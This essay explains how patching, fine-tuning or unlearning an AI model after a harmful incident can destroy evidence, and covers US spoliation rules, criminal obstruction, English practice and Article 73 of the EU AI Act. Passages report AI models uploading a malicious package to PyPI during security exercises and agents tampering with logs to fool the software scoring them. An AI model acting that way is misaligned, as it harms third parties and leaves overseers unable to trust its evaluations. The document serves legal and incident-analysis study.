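# Altering AI models after an incident: unlearning, fine-tuning and the destruction of evidence

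## What evidence a model holds and how it can be lost

When an AI system causes harm, the company that runs it will usually change it, often within days. It may train the model further, edit it, filter its inputs or outputs, or replace it with a newer one. These changes can protect future users, but they can also leave investigators, who tend to arrive months later, with a system that no longer behaves as it did on the day of the harm. Lawyers call it spoliation when a party destroys, alters or loses evidence that it had a duty to preserve. Courts have long dealt with shredded papers and wiped disks, but an AI model is a more unusual kind of evidence. It is a file of numbers that a developer can overwrite in an afternoon and copy just as easily.

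According to *Barriers to Evidence in AI-Related Cases and the Privatization of Proof* (Cen, Ismael and Zheng, 2026), one obstacle litigants face is that a company may update or retire a model, after which nobody can examine the version responsible for the behaviour in dispute. How serious this obstacle is depends on what the company kept and how much of the behaviour came from the model.

### The model and the system around it

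A language model is a neural network, which consists of layers of simple computing units with connections between them. Each connection has a strength, called its weight. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes training as a process in which an algorithm adjusts these weights whenever the network makes mistakes, until its performance improves. Nobody writes the rules by hand. A model with eight billion parameters is stored as eight billion learned numbers and a specification (the architecture) of how to combine them with an input. At two bytes per number, they fill about 16 gigabytes, which fits on a memory stick. No line in that file states the maximum dose of morphine, so somebody generally has to run the model to find out how it answers a question about the drug.

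A checkpoint is a saved copy of the weights at one moment. Developers save many during training and release one. Fine-tuning, the usual way to correct a fault, is further training of an existing model on a smaller set of examples. Some kinds of fine-tuning change the original weights, while others leave them intact and store the correction in a small separate file called an adapter, which can be removed to restore the old model. Model editing is more targeted. An engineer calculates a change to a few weight matrices to alter one association, such as the one between a drug and its dosing interval. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) cites work in which such edits noticeably lowered a model's scores on several benchmarks.

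Unlearning aims to make a trained model act as if it had never learned certain data, knowledge or behaviour. Marino, Kurmanji and Lane (2025), in *Bridge the Gaps between Machine Unlearning and AI Regulation*, give the formal version. A training algorithm A turns a dataset into a model M. Someone names a part of the data to forget, which leaves the remainder R. An unlearning algorithm U takes M and returns a new model, and it meets the standard if, for every set B of possible resulting models,

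P[U(M) ∈ B] ≤ e^ε · P[A(R) ∈ B] + δ,

and the same holds with the two probabilities swapped. In words, the result should be hard to tell apart from a model that the developer had trained on R alone. When ε and δ are both zero the unlearning is exact, and retraining from scratch on R achieves this by construction. Anything else is approximate. For an investigator the definition has an awkward implication, since a method that met it perfectly would return a model with no trace of the forgotten material. Practice is messier. A behaviour such as careless dosing often has no identifiable set of training examples behind it, and Marino and colleagues cite several papers that doubt whether current methods reach the goal in generative models at all.

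Users interact with a model's weights through a larger system. It includes a system prompt, which is text the operator places before every conversation, and may also include a database from which the software retrieves documents, a temperature setting that controls how much chance enters into the choice of words, and filters on inputs and outputs. *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (Sun, Parker and colleagues, 2026) screened 896 papers for definitions and then proposed its own. It defines the model as the trained parameters and their architecture, and the system as one or more models plus an interface and the configuration that connects everything. Under these definitions, an adapter belongs to the model, but the system prompt, retrieval database and temperature setting do not. Whether a filter does depends on whether it has trained parameters of its own. The distinction was meant for allocating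 regulatory duties, but it also matters for evidence, because a company could obey an order to "preserve the model", read in this sense, and still lose the system prompt.

Losing the system prompt can prevent investigators from explaining an incident. In May 2025 xAI's chatbot Grok began bringing up an alleged "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations. Ezell and colleagues recount that the company traced this to a change in the system prompt. Without the changed prompt, a perfect copy of Grok's weights would presumably have shown nothing unusual. Investigators therefore need the incident version, meaning the exact model and surrounding software that were running when the harm occurred.

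### An invented case, and what its experts would want

In an invented case, a company sells pharmacies an assistant built on an 8-billion-parameter model. The assistant recommends a dangerous dose in about 2% of the conversations in which a pharmacist asks about dosing, and a patient is harmed. The company patches the assistant on day 3 and receives a claim letter on day 10. When experts inspect the assistant on day 200, it answers correctly. Nobody has yet done anything obviously wrong. Whether evidence has been lost depends on how the company made the patch and whether it kept the old files.

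The experts want to see the assistant give a dangerous dose again. Because the software picks words partly by chance, one attempt shows little. If the assistant fails in 2% of dosing conversations, an expert needs about 149 independent conversations for a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure. The experts also want to measure the failure rate, since a fault that appears once in fifty conversations differs greatly from one that appears once in a million. Finally, they want to know where the fault came from and whether the company could have found it before release.

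Anthropic faced much the same questions in 2026 when it assessed incidents in which its Claude models gained access to real third-party systems during cybersecurity exercises. The prompts stated that there was no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left it open. In July Anthropic described the incidents as closer to operational failures, because the models' written reasoning kept referring to the internet as a simulation. Its researchers then reran the models from chosen points in the transcripts and changed the evidence they saw. In the most worrying incident, Claude Mythos 5 had uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public repository for Python software. When the researchers reran it with clearer signs that the environment was real, its actions changed little, and only unambiguous evidence made it stop. Partly because of these reruns, Anthropic abandoned its earlier interpretation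 and concluded that the models' reasoning was biased towards continuing the task. The transcripts recorded only what had happened, so the researchers needed a working copy of the model to find out what it would have done with different evidence.

An internal research model had stopped its attack once it concluded that its surroundings were real, but when Anthropic resampled that transcript, the model went on attacking in most runs. In a simulated replica of the PyPI scenario, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action roughly 80% of the time, while two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, did so roughly 30% of the time. Anthropic is cautious about how far simulated results carry over to the real world. Even so, the gap should worry any expert if a company offers a successor instead of the original model, because tests on these successors would have understated Mythos 5's rate by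 more than half.

Anthropic examined its own training data and production models but found no definitive root cause. OpenAI had similar trouble after an April 2025 update made its GPT-4o model sycophantic. According to Ezell and colleagues, the company suspected a combination of changes that had each looked beneficial alone. The weights may therefore be necessary for finding a cause, but not sufficient. According to The Decoder, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, wants investigators to be able to search training data for similar incidents. It also sees value in ablation tests, in which researchers remove parts of the training data and study the effect on behaviour.

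Anthropic conceded that its pre-release audits had not warned of misalignment this severe. It had never run a test exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and had no permitted solution. Evidence of what the pharmacy company could have known would lie partly in test plans and complaints, and partly in the old model. An expert can still run the dosing tests on that model that a careful developer would have run before release.

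### How the evidence goes missing

Dehghantanha and Homayoun (2026), in *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access*, rank the evidence in an AI system by how quickly it decays. Computations in the chip's memory are lost first, sometimes within a single request. The full text presented to the model follows, then network traffic and the host computer's memory, then logs, retrieval databases and the records of an agent's actions. Weights are eighth of nine, and only the training data lasts longer. The durable evidence is also the hardest for an injured party to obtain, because the developer normally keeps it. The ranking also suggests that weights hardly decay by themselves, so when they disappear it is generally because a person deleted them or set up a process that did.

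The usual routes are these:

- A patch overwrites the weights. If the engineer saves the corrected model over the old file and nobody kept a checkpoint, the incident version is gone from that machine.
- The provider retires an old version. This need not mean deletion. In its *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025), Anthropic explains that the cost and complexity of keeping models available to the public grow roughly in line with their number, whereas it calls preserving the weights a low-cost step and promises to do so for at least the company's lifetime. It retired Claude Opus 3 in January 2026 under that promise. A provider without such a policy may simply delete the file, and an outsider sees the same thing in both cases, a model that no longer answers.
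- Someone clears out checkpoints. Anthropic's promise covers publicly released models and those in significant internal use. One of its 2026 incidents involved an early checkpoint of Claude Opus 4.6, a kind of file that the wording does not clearly protect, and Anthropic identified that incident only in August, seven months after it happened.
- The operator changes a prompt, a filter or the documents in the retrieval database. These edits take minutes, and without a version history they leave no earlier state to return to.
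- Logs expire. Ezell and colleagues report that Anthropic kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default in 2025, and for up to two years where it detected a violation of its usage policies; some approved customers had agreements under which it stored nothing by default. If the pharmacy company follows a 30-day rule, the fatal conversation is still on file when the claim letter arrives and has been gone for months when the experts do.

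Even a complete set of files may not be enough to replay the original conversation. Dehghantanha and Homayoun write that a replay can depend on factors including the random seed, the inference settings, the state of connected tools and how requests were routed between models. Companies often record none of these.

### Repair, housekeeping and concealment

The patch on day 3 is clearly justified, because knowingly leaving a product to recommend dangerous doses in order to preserve evidence would be worse than altering the evidence. Marino and colleagues list several good reasons to change a trained model, including removing the influence of mislabelled or outdated data, reducing bias, and undoing the effect of poisoned training examples. Companies also delete old logs because storage costs money and the logs are a privacy risk, and they usually set the deletion schedule before anyone was harmed.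 In *Mehrara v. Canada*, a dispute over a visa refusal that Cen and colleagues discuss, the spreadsheets from the immigration authorities' software were unavailable because the authorities deleted them daily.

Deliberate concealment can leave the same files behind as an innocent change. Fine-tuning a model to stop recommending dangerous doses produces the same weights whether the engineer wanted to protect patients or to defeat a legal claim. A log deleted under a retention schedule leaves the same gap whether the schedule was innocent or somebody shortened it last week. Proof of motive is therefore mostly found outside the model, in dates, change tickets and messages. Law360's *OpenAI Accused Of Hiding Evidence In NYT Copyright Fight* reports a sanctions motion in which The New York Times and other news organisations accuse OpenAI of deleting ChatGPT logs and hiding its search tools. These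 are so far only allegations. AI agents may also try to tamper with logs themselves. Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, reports that agents in an OpenAI evaluation did so to trick the software that scored them.

Whether a company kept the old version of a model helps to distinguish repair from the destruction of evidence. Repair requires changing the system that patients and pharmacists use, but it almost never requires destroying the old copy, which is sixteen gigabytes and endangers nobody on a disconnected drive. A company that saved the old version before patching on day 3 can answer the claim letter more easily than one that overwrote it and has to explain why, though the reason may be no worse than haste. This argument is weaker when the old copy is itself the problem. Much unlearning research began with the right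 to be forgotten, and a checkpoint that still holds someone's personal data may be what that person has asked the company to erase.

### When a change destroys evidence

Changing a model destroys evidence only if no faithful copy survives and nobody can recover the behaviour or prove it another way. A faithful copy must include the prompt, settings, filters and retrieval documents as well as the weights. If the pharmacy company saved all of these on day 2, the experts lost no evidence when it patched the model. If it saved only the weights, their copy may give dangerous doses at a rate other than 2%, or not at all.

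If it saved nothing, the experts can still try to recover the behaviour from the patched model, or work without the model. Cen and colleagues distinguish seven kinds of access (to the model, data, documentation, logs, expertise, computing power and infrastructure) and argue that one can often substitute for another. With logs of 5,000 dosing conversations, about 100 of them containing dangerous answers, the experts could establish the 2% rate without any model at all. But they could not tell from those logs what the assistant would have answered had the pharmacist put the question differently, and they would learn little about why it failed. Dehghantanha and Homayoun reach a similar result in an imagined case in which a financial adviser's assistant steers clients into a fraudulent product. The provider still holds the weights and the fine-tuning data, and can trace the fault to poisoned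 examples with high confidence. An outside regulator, who has only transcripts and a model that has since changed, can offer only a low-confidence finding about the same events.

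## When courts require a model to be preserved

When a company loses the only copy of a model, American courts treat the loss as spoliation only if the company had a duty to keep that copy. The duty usually begins when a lawsuit becomes foreseeable. In federal courts, Rule 37(e) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure determines what a judge may do about lost electronic information. Neither the duty nor the rule was written with AI in mind, and according to Kilpatrick's *Discoverability of Generative AI Prompts and Outputs*, a law firm's alert to clients, no court has created a special preservation standard for generative AI. The decisions so far mostly concern prompts and logs, as in the copyright litigation against OpenAI, so applying them to weights takes some guesswork.

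### When the duty begins

A company must start preserving evidence once litigation is reasonably foreseeable, which can be well before anyone files a claim. *Amended Rule 37(e)* (Allman, 2017) describes the question of when litigation becomes foreseeable as intensely fact-specific, and cites a decision that required more than "an equivocal statement of discontent" from the other side. The drafters' official note to the rule, which appears in the U.S. District Court for the District of New Jersey's *Federal Rules of Civil Procedure*, warns judges against hindsight because early events often reveal little about the lawsuit that follows.

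In the pharmacy case, the company had a duty to preserve the model from day 10, when the claim letter arrived. Whether it already had that duty on day 3 depends on what it knew when it made the patch. If a hospital had reported that the assistant's advice hurt a patient, a judge would probably find that a lawsuit was foreseeable. If a tester had only noticed some wrong doses and nobody at the company knew of an injury, the duty had probably not begun. Rule 37(e) does not apply to information lost before the duty begins.

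A party's own records can show whether it expected a lawsuit. In *WeRide v. Huang*, a trade-secret case between two self-driving car companies, a former WeRide employee argued that the duty to preserve evidence arose only when WeRide filed its complaint. Winston & Strawn's *Evidence Spoliation by Autonomous Car Startup Results in Sanctions* (2020) recounts that the judge disagreed because the employee's internet searches indicated that the employee expected to be sued. A company can also reveal this expectation by claiming the protection that American law gives to certain documents prepared by a party or its lawyers in anticipation of litigation. If the pharmacy company claims this protection for an incident review dated day 2, it can hardly argue that it did not foresee a lawsuit on day 3.

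### What the company must keep, and whose files count

In *Zubulake v. UBS Warburg*, a 2003 ruling that Kilpatrick quotes, the court held that anyone who expects to be a party to a lawsuit must not destroy "unique, relevant evidence that might be ...". Because the duty applies to unique evidence, a company with ten identical copies of the incident version may delete nine of them. But an earlier checkpoint is a different file, and it could be relevant if the parties dispute when the fault appeared.

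Other laws may require a company to keep records for other purposes, as some EU rules do. The rule's drafters caution that breaking such a requirement does not by itself prove that the company failed in its duty to an opponent in court. However, Allman mentions a case, *CTB v. Hog Slat*, in which a company's failure to follow its own preservation policy was enough to trigger the duty. A developer that has promised to keep its old models may therefore find it harder to explain why one is missing.

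The duty covers information in a party's possession, custody or control. Subject to Inquiry, a blog of the law firm McGuireWoods, explains that control can include anything the party has the legal right or practical ability to obtain. If the pharmacy company runs the model on its own servers, it clearly controls the weights. If it rents access from a developer, it controls the system prompt, the retrieval database and its own logs, and perhaps has a contractual right to export usage data, but it probably cannot demand the weights. The developer has the weights, but if it has never heard of the patient, it has no reason to expect a lawsuit. The incident version could then disappear without either company breaching its duty, so a claimant's lawyer should write to both early.

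In *Silvestri v. General Motors Corporation*, Judge Niemeyer (2001) held that a party who expects litigation but cannot preserve the evidence, because it does not own or control it, must still tell the opponent how to get access to it or warn that it may be destroyed. By this reasoning, if the pharmacy company learns that its supplier will retire the model on day 60, it should tell the claimant. But *Silvestri* concerned a crashed car, and a court might not extend the duty to a model on someone else's servers.

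### Which steps are reasonable

Lawyers usually begin with a litigation hold, an instruction to suspend routine deletion and keep whatever may be relevant. Rule 37(e) calls for reasonable steps, and its drafters say they do not expect perfection. A judge should consider the party's resources and experience of litigation, and may accept a cheap method of preservation if it works about as well as an expensive one. Allman describes one court that excused a company for losing a computer's browsing history when it routinely replaced the machine. Another did not excuse a party that had kept its electronic data only as a single paper copy and then lost it.

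Cost is a weak excuse for losing weights that fit on a memory stick, though a better one for losing some of the surrounding material, such as years of conversation logs full of health information. Misunderstanding may be a more common problem. An engineer told to preserve "documents" may not realise that saving a corrected model over the old file violates that instruction. Subject to Inquiry warns that hold notices limited to email, documents and traditional databases may miss AI-generated content, and the same seems to apply to weights. It adds that courts do not yet appear to have worked out which steps are reasonable for AI.

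If the company had copied the incident version before the patch and then lost the copy when a cloud service failed, it would probably be safe. The drafters give nearly the same example of a loss that can happen despite reasonable steps, but add that a judge may ask whether the company knew of the risk and protected against it.

### What Rule 37(e) allows a judge to do

Once a judge finds that a company should have preserved the information and lost it through a lack of reasonable steps, the next question is whether it can be "restored or replaced through additional discovery". Discovery is the stage of a lawsuit in which each side can demand relevant material from the other and from third parties. The wording comes from the rule itself, which Thomson Reuters' *Rule 37. Failure to Make Disclosures or to Cooperate in Discovery; Sanctions* (2022) reprints. The available measures depend on the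 judge's findings:

| What the judge finds | What the judge may do under Rule 37(e) |
|---|---|
| The loss came before the duty began, or despite reasonable steps | Nothing |
| The company should have prevented the loss, but discovery can restore or replace the information | Impose no sanction for the loss; other rules allow the judge to order more discovery and decide who pays |
| Nothing can restore or replace the information, and the loss prejudices the other side | Order measures "no greater than necessary to cure the prejudice" |
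| Nothing can restore or replace the information, and the company intended to deprive the other side of it | Presume that the information was unfavourable, tell the jury that it may or must do so, dismiss the case or enter a default judgment |

A default judgment means the defendant loses without a trial on the merits. The presumption and the jury instruction are forms of adverse inference, a finding that the lost evidence would have hurt the party that lost it.

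Courts enforce the requirement that lost evidence be irreplaceable. In *Hubbard v. Crow*, the missing evidence was the unedited version of a podcast recording, which someone had later edited at the plaintiffs' request. Editing the recording was similar to patching a model. According to the National Law Review's *Rethinking Discovery Obligations for Modern Digital Files* (2025), the court denied sanctions because the defendant had not shown that the unedited version could not be restored or replaced.

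The pharmacy company could restore the model exactly if it found another copy, perhaps in a backup or on a customer's server. It might replace some of the information with logs. A third option, peculiar to AI, is a relearning test, in which outside experts briefly fine-tune the model to check whether a removed behaviour returns unusually fast. This can sometimes bring the behaviour back. If the claimant's expert runs the test and the patched assistant gives dangerous doses again, the company can argue that discovery has replaced the lost evidence, so the judge is not allowed to punish it for overwriting the old file.

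But to argue that the recovered model replaces the original, the company must accept that the recovered behaviour is what the assistant did before the patch, which is much of what the claimant wants to prove. The claimant's expert, meanwhile, cannot easily tell the jury that the recovered model is a faithful reconstruction and also tell the judge that the original is irreplaceable. The claimant will probably argue that discovery has replaced only some of the evidence. A recovered model may show that the assistant could give dangerous doses, but not that it did so in 2% of conversations, or in response to which questions. No court seems to have ruled on the point yet. Courts do have precedent for making the company pay for the attempted recovery, since Allman describes a case in which the court ordered further discovery at the expense of the party accused of the loss.

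Prejudice means that the loss damages the other side's ability to make its case. Allman cites a ruling that the lost information must have been important enough to make a difference. The drafters deliberately did not specify which side must prove prejudice, because it can be unfair to make a party prove the content of evidence it never saw. If the pharmacy company kept enough logs to establish the 2% failure rate, the claimant has lost less, but still cannot test the old model. If the dispute is about whether the company should have known of the fault, being unable to test the model could well be enough to establish prejudice.

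If the loss caused prejudice but the judge does not find intent, the drafters suggest excluding a particular item of evidence that the lost material might have contradicted. The company's demonstration, on day 200, that its assistant answers correctly is the obvious candidate here. The judge could also let both sides tell the jury about the loss, as in *Nuvasive v. Madsen Medical*, one of Allman's examples. Some judges are wary of this. In antitrust litigation over airline baggage fees, the court excluded such evidence because it would have turned the trial into one about "discovery practices and abuses". Without a finding of intent, a judge cannot bar the company's central defence.

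### A document or a crashed car

Rule 37(e) applies only to electronically stored information. If weights counted as a physical product, a careless company could face much harsher sanctions.

*Silvestri* shows how harsh courts can be when evidence is not preserved. In November 1994 Mark Silvestri, drunk and speeding, crashed a borrowed Chevrolet into a utility pole, and the airbag did not open. His lawyer hired two experts, who inspected the car and blamed the airbag. One of them told the lawyer that General Motors needed to see the car, but nobody informed the company. The car stayed unrepaired for more than three months before an insurance company sold it to a repair business, which fixed and resold it. General Motors heard of the accident almost three years after it happened, when Silvestri sued, and eventually traced the repaired car to Quebec.

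General Motors needed measurements of the crushed metal at many points to work out the speed and direction of the impact. Silvestri's experts had taken only one and did not record it. An electronic module in the car still held data showing no airbag defect, but one of the experts questioned whether the module was original. The trial court dismissed the case, and the appeals court affirmed. Judge Niemeyer wrote that dismissal requires either egregious conduct or prejudice so severe that it substantially denies the other side the ability to defend itself. The record did not show whether the lawyer had kept quiet deliberately or through carelessness, but the prejudice was enough to justify dismissal. Judge Traxler dissented from the dismissal because General Motors' own expert had testified that he had enough information to form an opinion.

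This closely resembles patching a model, because the repairers had no reason to hide anything but destroyed the evidence in the course of their ordinary work. Preserving part of the evidence can still be enough to avoid dismissal. In *Musick v. Dorel Juvenile Group Inc. et al* (2011), in the Western District of Virginia, the plaintiffs kept the child seat at issue but let a salvage company destroy the minivan it had been in, and the judge refused to dismiss the case. A company that kept its weights but lost the system prompt would be in a similar position.

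Some courts used to be nearly as strict about electronic evidence. In *Residential Funding v. DeGeorge* (2002), a contract dispute, one side had trouble retrieving emails from backup tapes and failed to produce them in time for trial. The Second Circuit, the federal appeals court in New York, held that even negligence could justify an adverse inference. It reasoned that "each party should bear the risk of its own negligence", as quoted in Cleary Gottlieb's *Second Circuit Clarifies Spoliation Law in Hoffer v. Tellone*.

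The 2015 amendment to Rule 37(e) rejected this approach for electronic information. The drafters argued that people destroy evidence on purpose because it hurts them, whereas evidence lost by accident could have favoured either side. Tests of an overwritten pharmacy model, for example, might have shown a failure rate of 4%, or of 0.5%. Under the amended rule, courts can respond to negligence, even gross negligence, only with measures that cure prejudice. By 2017 Allman had counted more than 60 decisions that ignored the new rule, often without explanation, and the Second Circuit did not squarely confirm that the rule had displaced *Residential Funding* until *Hoffer v. Tellone* (2025). The court left the old standard in place for non-electronic evidence.

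A judge would most likely apply Rule 37(e) to model weights. As Subject to Inquiry notes, Rule 34 defines electronically stored information to include "data or data compilations" in any medium from which someone can obtain information, and a file of learned numbers easily fits that definition. A claimant could reply that the assistant is the product that caused the injury, and that experts need to test it much as General Motors needed to measure the car. This argument has some merit, because the drafters justified the 2015 rule by the growing volume of electronic data and the expense of keeping too much of it, and neither is much of a concern with one sixteen-gigabyte file. But the rule has no exception for data that works like a machine. The question is harder when the model runs inside a physical device such as an infusion pump, since a court might apply the older law to the pump and Rule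 37(e) to the weights stored in it.

### How intent is proved

To obtain an adverse inference under Rule 37(e), the claimant must show that the company meant to stop the other side from using the lost information in the lawsuit. Showing that the company deleted a file on purpose is not enough. In *Hoffer*, the Second Circuit held that claimants must prove this intent by a preponderance of the evidence, meaning more likely than not, and acknowledged that they often have to rely on circumstantial evidence.

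The case also shows that such evidence is often not enough. Richard Hoffer sued police officers over an arrest in which one of them had used a taser. That officer testified that the video of the first use "had somehow been overwritten". Hoffer's girlfriend testified that another officer had held up a USB drive and said that it showed everything the police did and nothing that Hoffer did. The trial judge was not convinced that the missing video had ever existed, and doubted that there had been a cover-up, since the officers openly admitted using the taser twice. The appeals court upheld the judge's refusal to give an adverse-inference instruction. In *Perez v. Molina* (2025), the Southern District of New York was sure that footage had existed. It found that the defendants had failed to take reasonable steps to preserve the footage, that nothing could replace it and that its loss had prejudiced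 the plaintiff, but it found no intent to deprive.

In the pharmacy case, an expert or lawyer would look at several kinds of record:

- **Timing.** Overwriting the weights on day 3, hours after a report of dangerous doses, fits an emergency repair. Deleting them on day 11, the day after the claim letter, needs another explanation.
- **Departures from the normal release process.** If the company's software archives every old version automatically and somebody switched this off for one release, the change log should show who did it. Haste can explain a skipped step, but switching off an archive takes extra work.
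- **Internal messages.** A note asking a colleague to get rid of the old model before the lawyers want it would come close to settling the matter. Messages about patient safety, or about a full disk, point the other way.
- **Deletion of the last copy.** Wiping the final backup does nothing more for patients once the faulty model is out of the pharmacies. If the company answers that the backup contained personal data, the claimant can check whether it also deleted its other models trained on the same data.

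Telling customers on day 3 that the assistant had been giving dangerous doses would help the company, because it would then be harder to believe that the company overwrote the weights to hide this. The officers' admission helped them in a similar way in *Hoffer*.

Under a separate provision, Rule 37(b), a judge can impose sanctions up to dismissal or default on a party that disobeys a discovery order, and the text does not require intent to deprive. In *WeRide*, the court had issued an injunction forbidding the defendants to destroy or alter source code and related material. According to Winston & Strawn, the startup AllRide left in place its policy of deleting emails after 90 days, and forensic evidence indicated that it had also modified its source code. The deleted emails included weekly engineering reports that might have explained the changes. The judge called the amount of spoliation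 "staggering" and entered default under both provisions. A claimant who fears that a company will alter a model should therefore ask early for a preservation order that names the weights.

Even if intent is proven, the judge does not have to impose the most severe sanctions. The drafters advise against them where the lost information was unimportant or a milder measure would be enough. An adverse inference may also be hard to word for a model. If nobody measured the failure rate, the jury can presume that the old version was dangerous but has no basis for choosing between a rate of 2% and one of 10%.

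### Obstructing a federal investigation

Destroying a model can also be a crime. Section 1519 of Title 18 of the United States Code applies to anyone who knowingly alters, destroys or conceals a "record, document, or tangible object" with intent to obstruct a matter within the jurisdiction of a federal agency. The maximum sentence is 20 years in prison. The statute also covers acts in contemplation of an investigation that has not yet begun.

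The Supreme Court considered the reach of the statute's phrase "tangible object" in the case of John Yates, a commercial fisherman convicted of having undersized fish thrown back into the sea after an inspector found them on board. SCOTUSblog's *Yates v. United States* (2015) records a 5–4 decision for Yates. Justice Ginsburg, writing for four justices, read the phrase to mean an object used to record or preserve information. Justice Alito supplied the fifth vote on slightly different grounds. The ABA Journal's *Is a fish a 'tangible object'?* explains that he limited the phrase to things similar to records or documents. Justice Kagan argued in dissent that the statute covers physical evidence of every kind.

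Yates's victory does little to help someone who wipes a model. The drive that holds the weights preserves information, so it should qualify under any of the three readings, and a prosecutor could also call the file itself a record. But the statute covers only federal matters, and a private claim letter is not one, so the pharmacy company would have to be trying to obstruct something like an inquiry by the Food and Drug Administration. The prosecution would have to prove that purpose beyond reasonable doubt. An engineer who overwrote the weights on day 3 to protect patients lacks that intent, even if a civil court faults the failure to keep a backup.

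### Why the patch itself is protected

A company might hesitate to fix a dangerous assistant if a jury could treat the fix as an admission of fault. Rule 407 of the Federal Rules of Evidence removes most of this worry. When somebody takes a measure that would have made an earlier injury less likely, the other side cannot use it to prove negligence, culpable conduct, a defect in the product or its design, or the need for a warning. The claimant's lawyer therefore cannot argue that the assistant must have been defective because the company patched it on day 3.

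Rule 407's protection is limited. A court may admit evidence of the patch for other purposes, such as contradicting a witness or showing that a safer design was feasible if the company denies it. If an executive testifies that no further safeguard was possible, the claimant can produce the one the company installed three days after the injury. The rule also restricts only what a party may use as evidence at trial. It does not exempt the patch from discovery, stop a claimant from using the patch's date and method to show how the old version disappeared, or prevent an expert from testing the unpatched model if a copy exists.

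The day 3 patch was therefore not spoliation in itself. If the company saved the incident version first, it lost no evidence. If it overwrote the only copy before it knew of any injury, it probably had no duty yet to preserve it. If it already knew that a patient had been harmed, the overwriting probably was spoliation. Even then, if the company did not intend to deprive the claimant of the model and nothing can replace it, a federal judge could do no more than cure the prejudice. The company would be in far more danger if it had kept a copy on day 3 and deleted it after the letter arrived.

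### The English approach

English courts handle the same questions with fewer fixed steps. According to Lewis Silkin's *The duty to preserve documents* (2026), the duty begins as soon as litigation is contemplated, and solicitors must tell their clients about it. In the Business and Property Courts, which hear most large commercial cases, a party must also suspend relevant deletion processes, notify employees and former employees in writing, and take reasonable steps to stop third parties from destroying documents they hold for it. The last requirement could matter to a pharmacy company whose supplier holds the company's logs.

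England's procedural rules define a document as "anything in which information of any description is recorded". Model weights would probably qualify, so an English judge has less reason to ask whether they are more like a file or a physical object such as a car. England also has no equivalent of the American rule that reserves adverse inferences for intentional loss. When lost documents have prejudiced the other side, English courts have made costs orders and drawn adverse inferences. They have also ordered the forensic recovery of deleted files and, in serious cases, thrown out a party's claim or defence. A company that carelessly overwrote its model after receiving a claim letter might therefore fare worse in London than in New York.

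As of August 2026, Lewis Silkin knew of no English case on preserving generative AI material. In the older case of *Provimi France v Stour Bay* (2022), a company permanently deleted potentially relevant documents under its retention policy because an in-house lawyer unfamiliar with English procedure had not understood which ones to keep. An engineer told to keep "relevant documents" could make a similar mistake by not thinking to keep a checkpoint.

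## What regulators require before a system is changed

Courts usually deal with the loss of evidence after it happens. A regulator can act earlier, by requiring a company to report an incident before it changes the system, or by ordering it to keep particular files. The most direct rule of this kind is Article 73 of the European Union's AI Act. It requires a company to give notice but not to preserve a copy of the system, and as of December 2026 it probably binds nobody. Other rules can instead require a company to destroy a model.

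### What Article 73 requires

Article 73 applies to providers of high-risk AI systems. A provider is the company that develops a system, or has it developed, and markets it under its own name. The organisation that uses the system is called the deployer. High-risk systems include safety components of products such as lifts, and systems used for any of a list of sensitive purposes, such as hiring and credit scoring.

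An incident is serious if the system directly or indirectly leads to a death or serious harm to someone's health, a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of legal obligations that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) gives an example of an indirect link, in which a system misreads a medical image and a physician makes the wrong diagnosis as a result.

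The provider must report as soon as it establishes a causal link between the system and the incident, or a reasonable likelihood of one. The deadline is normally 15 days after it learns of the incident, but 10 days if someone has died, and two days for a disruption of critical infrastructure or an infringement that spreads across several countries. The first report may be incomplete.

Under paragraph 6 of the consolidated text in the European Commission's *Article 73*, the provider must then investigate without delay, and the investigation must include a risk assessment and corrective action. The provider must inform the authorities before carrying out "any investigation which involves altering the AI system concerned" if the alteration could affect a later evaluation of the causes.

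The wording comes almost unchanged from Article 89 of the EU's Medical Device Regulation of 2017, which also protects samples from the same batch as the device. The rule makes sense for a hip implant, because an engineer who cuts the implant open cannot put it back together. But an engineer can copy an AI model and experiment on the copy without altering the original, so investigations rarely destroy the evidence. Repairs are more likely to destroy it, and the paragraph does not explicitly mention them.

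### Whether the rule covers an urgent repair

Suppose software that ranks emergency calls gives a heart attack low priority and the caller dies. The provider wants to retrain the model that evening. On a narrow reading, paragraph 6 does not apply, because retraining a model to fix it is not an investigation.

The first half of the paragraph undermines this reading, because it makes corrective action part of the investigation that the provider must perform. Retraining also alters the evidence in the same way whatever the engineer's purpose. The European Commission takes the broad view in its draft, which requires notice of any change that could hamper the authorities' assessment. It lists software updates and configuration changes to components involved in the incident, as well as overwritten training data and modified log files. The law firm Taylor Wessing (2025) reads the rule similarly,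 advising that the provider must not make such changes before informing the authorities, without limiting this to investigations. The broad reading seems better, though no final guidance confirms it.

The provider has to inform the authorities before changing the system, but it does not have to wait for their permission. This does not force anyone to leave a dangerous system running, because the provider could send a short notice and install the retrained model the same day, or switch the system off in the meantime.

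It is less clear when the restriction starts. Paragraph 6 begins "Following the reporting of a serious incident", so a provider that patches on day 3 and reports on day 12 could argue that the restriction had not yet started. The restriction would apply to this provider on Taylor Wessing's reading, but might not on a literal one. The provider may also need to investigate before it can establish the causal link that triggers the report. On any reading, the rule does not cover a routine update made between the harm and its discovery, because the provider cannot give notice of an incident it does not know about.

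A bigger weakness is that paragraph 6 does not require the provider to keep the old version. The provider can overwrite the weights once it has informed the authorities without breaching the paragraph. The authorities must take appropriate measures within seven days of the report and could demand a copy, but by then the provider may no longer have one. Elsewhere the Act requires providers to keep technical documentation for ten years and automatically generated logs for at least six months, but neither obligation mentions weights.

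Still, paragraph 6 gives providers a reason to save the version involved in the incident. If the authorities can examine an exact copy of the old system, the provider can argue that its patch does not affect their evaluation.

Deployers have more freedom than providers. Under the European Commission's draft, a deployer that identifies a serious incident should tell the provider within 24 hours, and takes on the provider's duties only if it cannot reach the provider. If it can, paragraph 6 does not stop it from rewriting its system prompt the same day.

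### When the rule binds anyone

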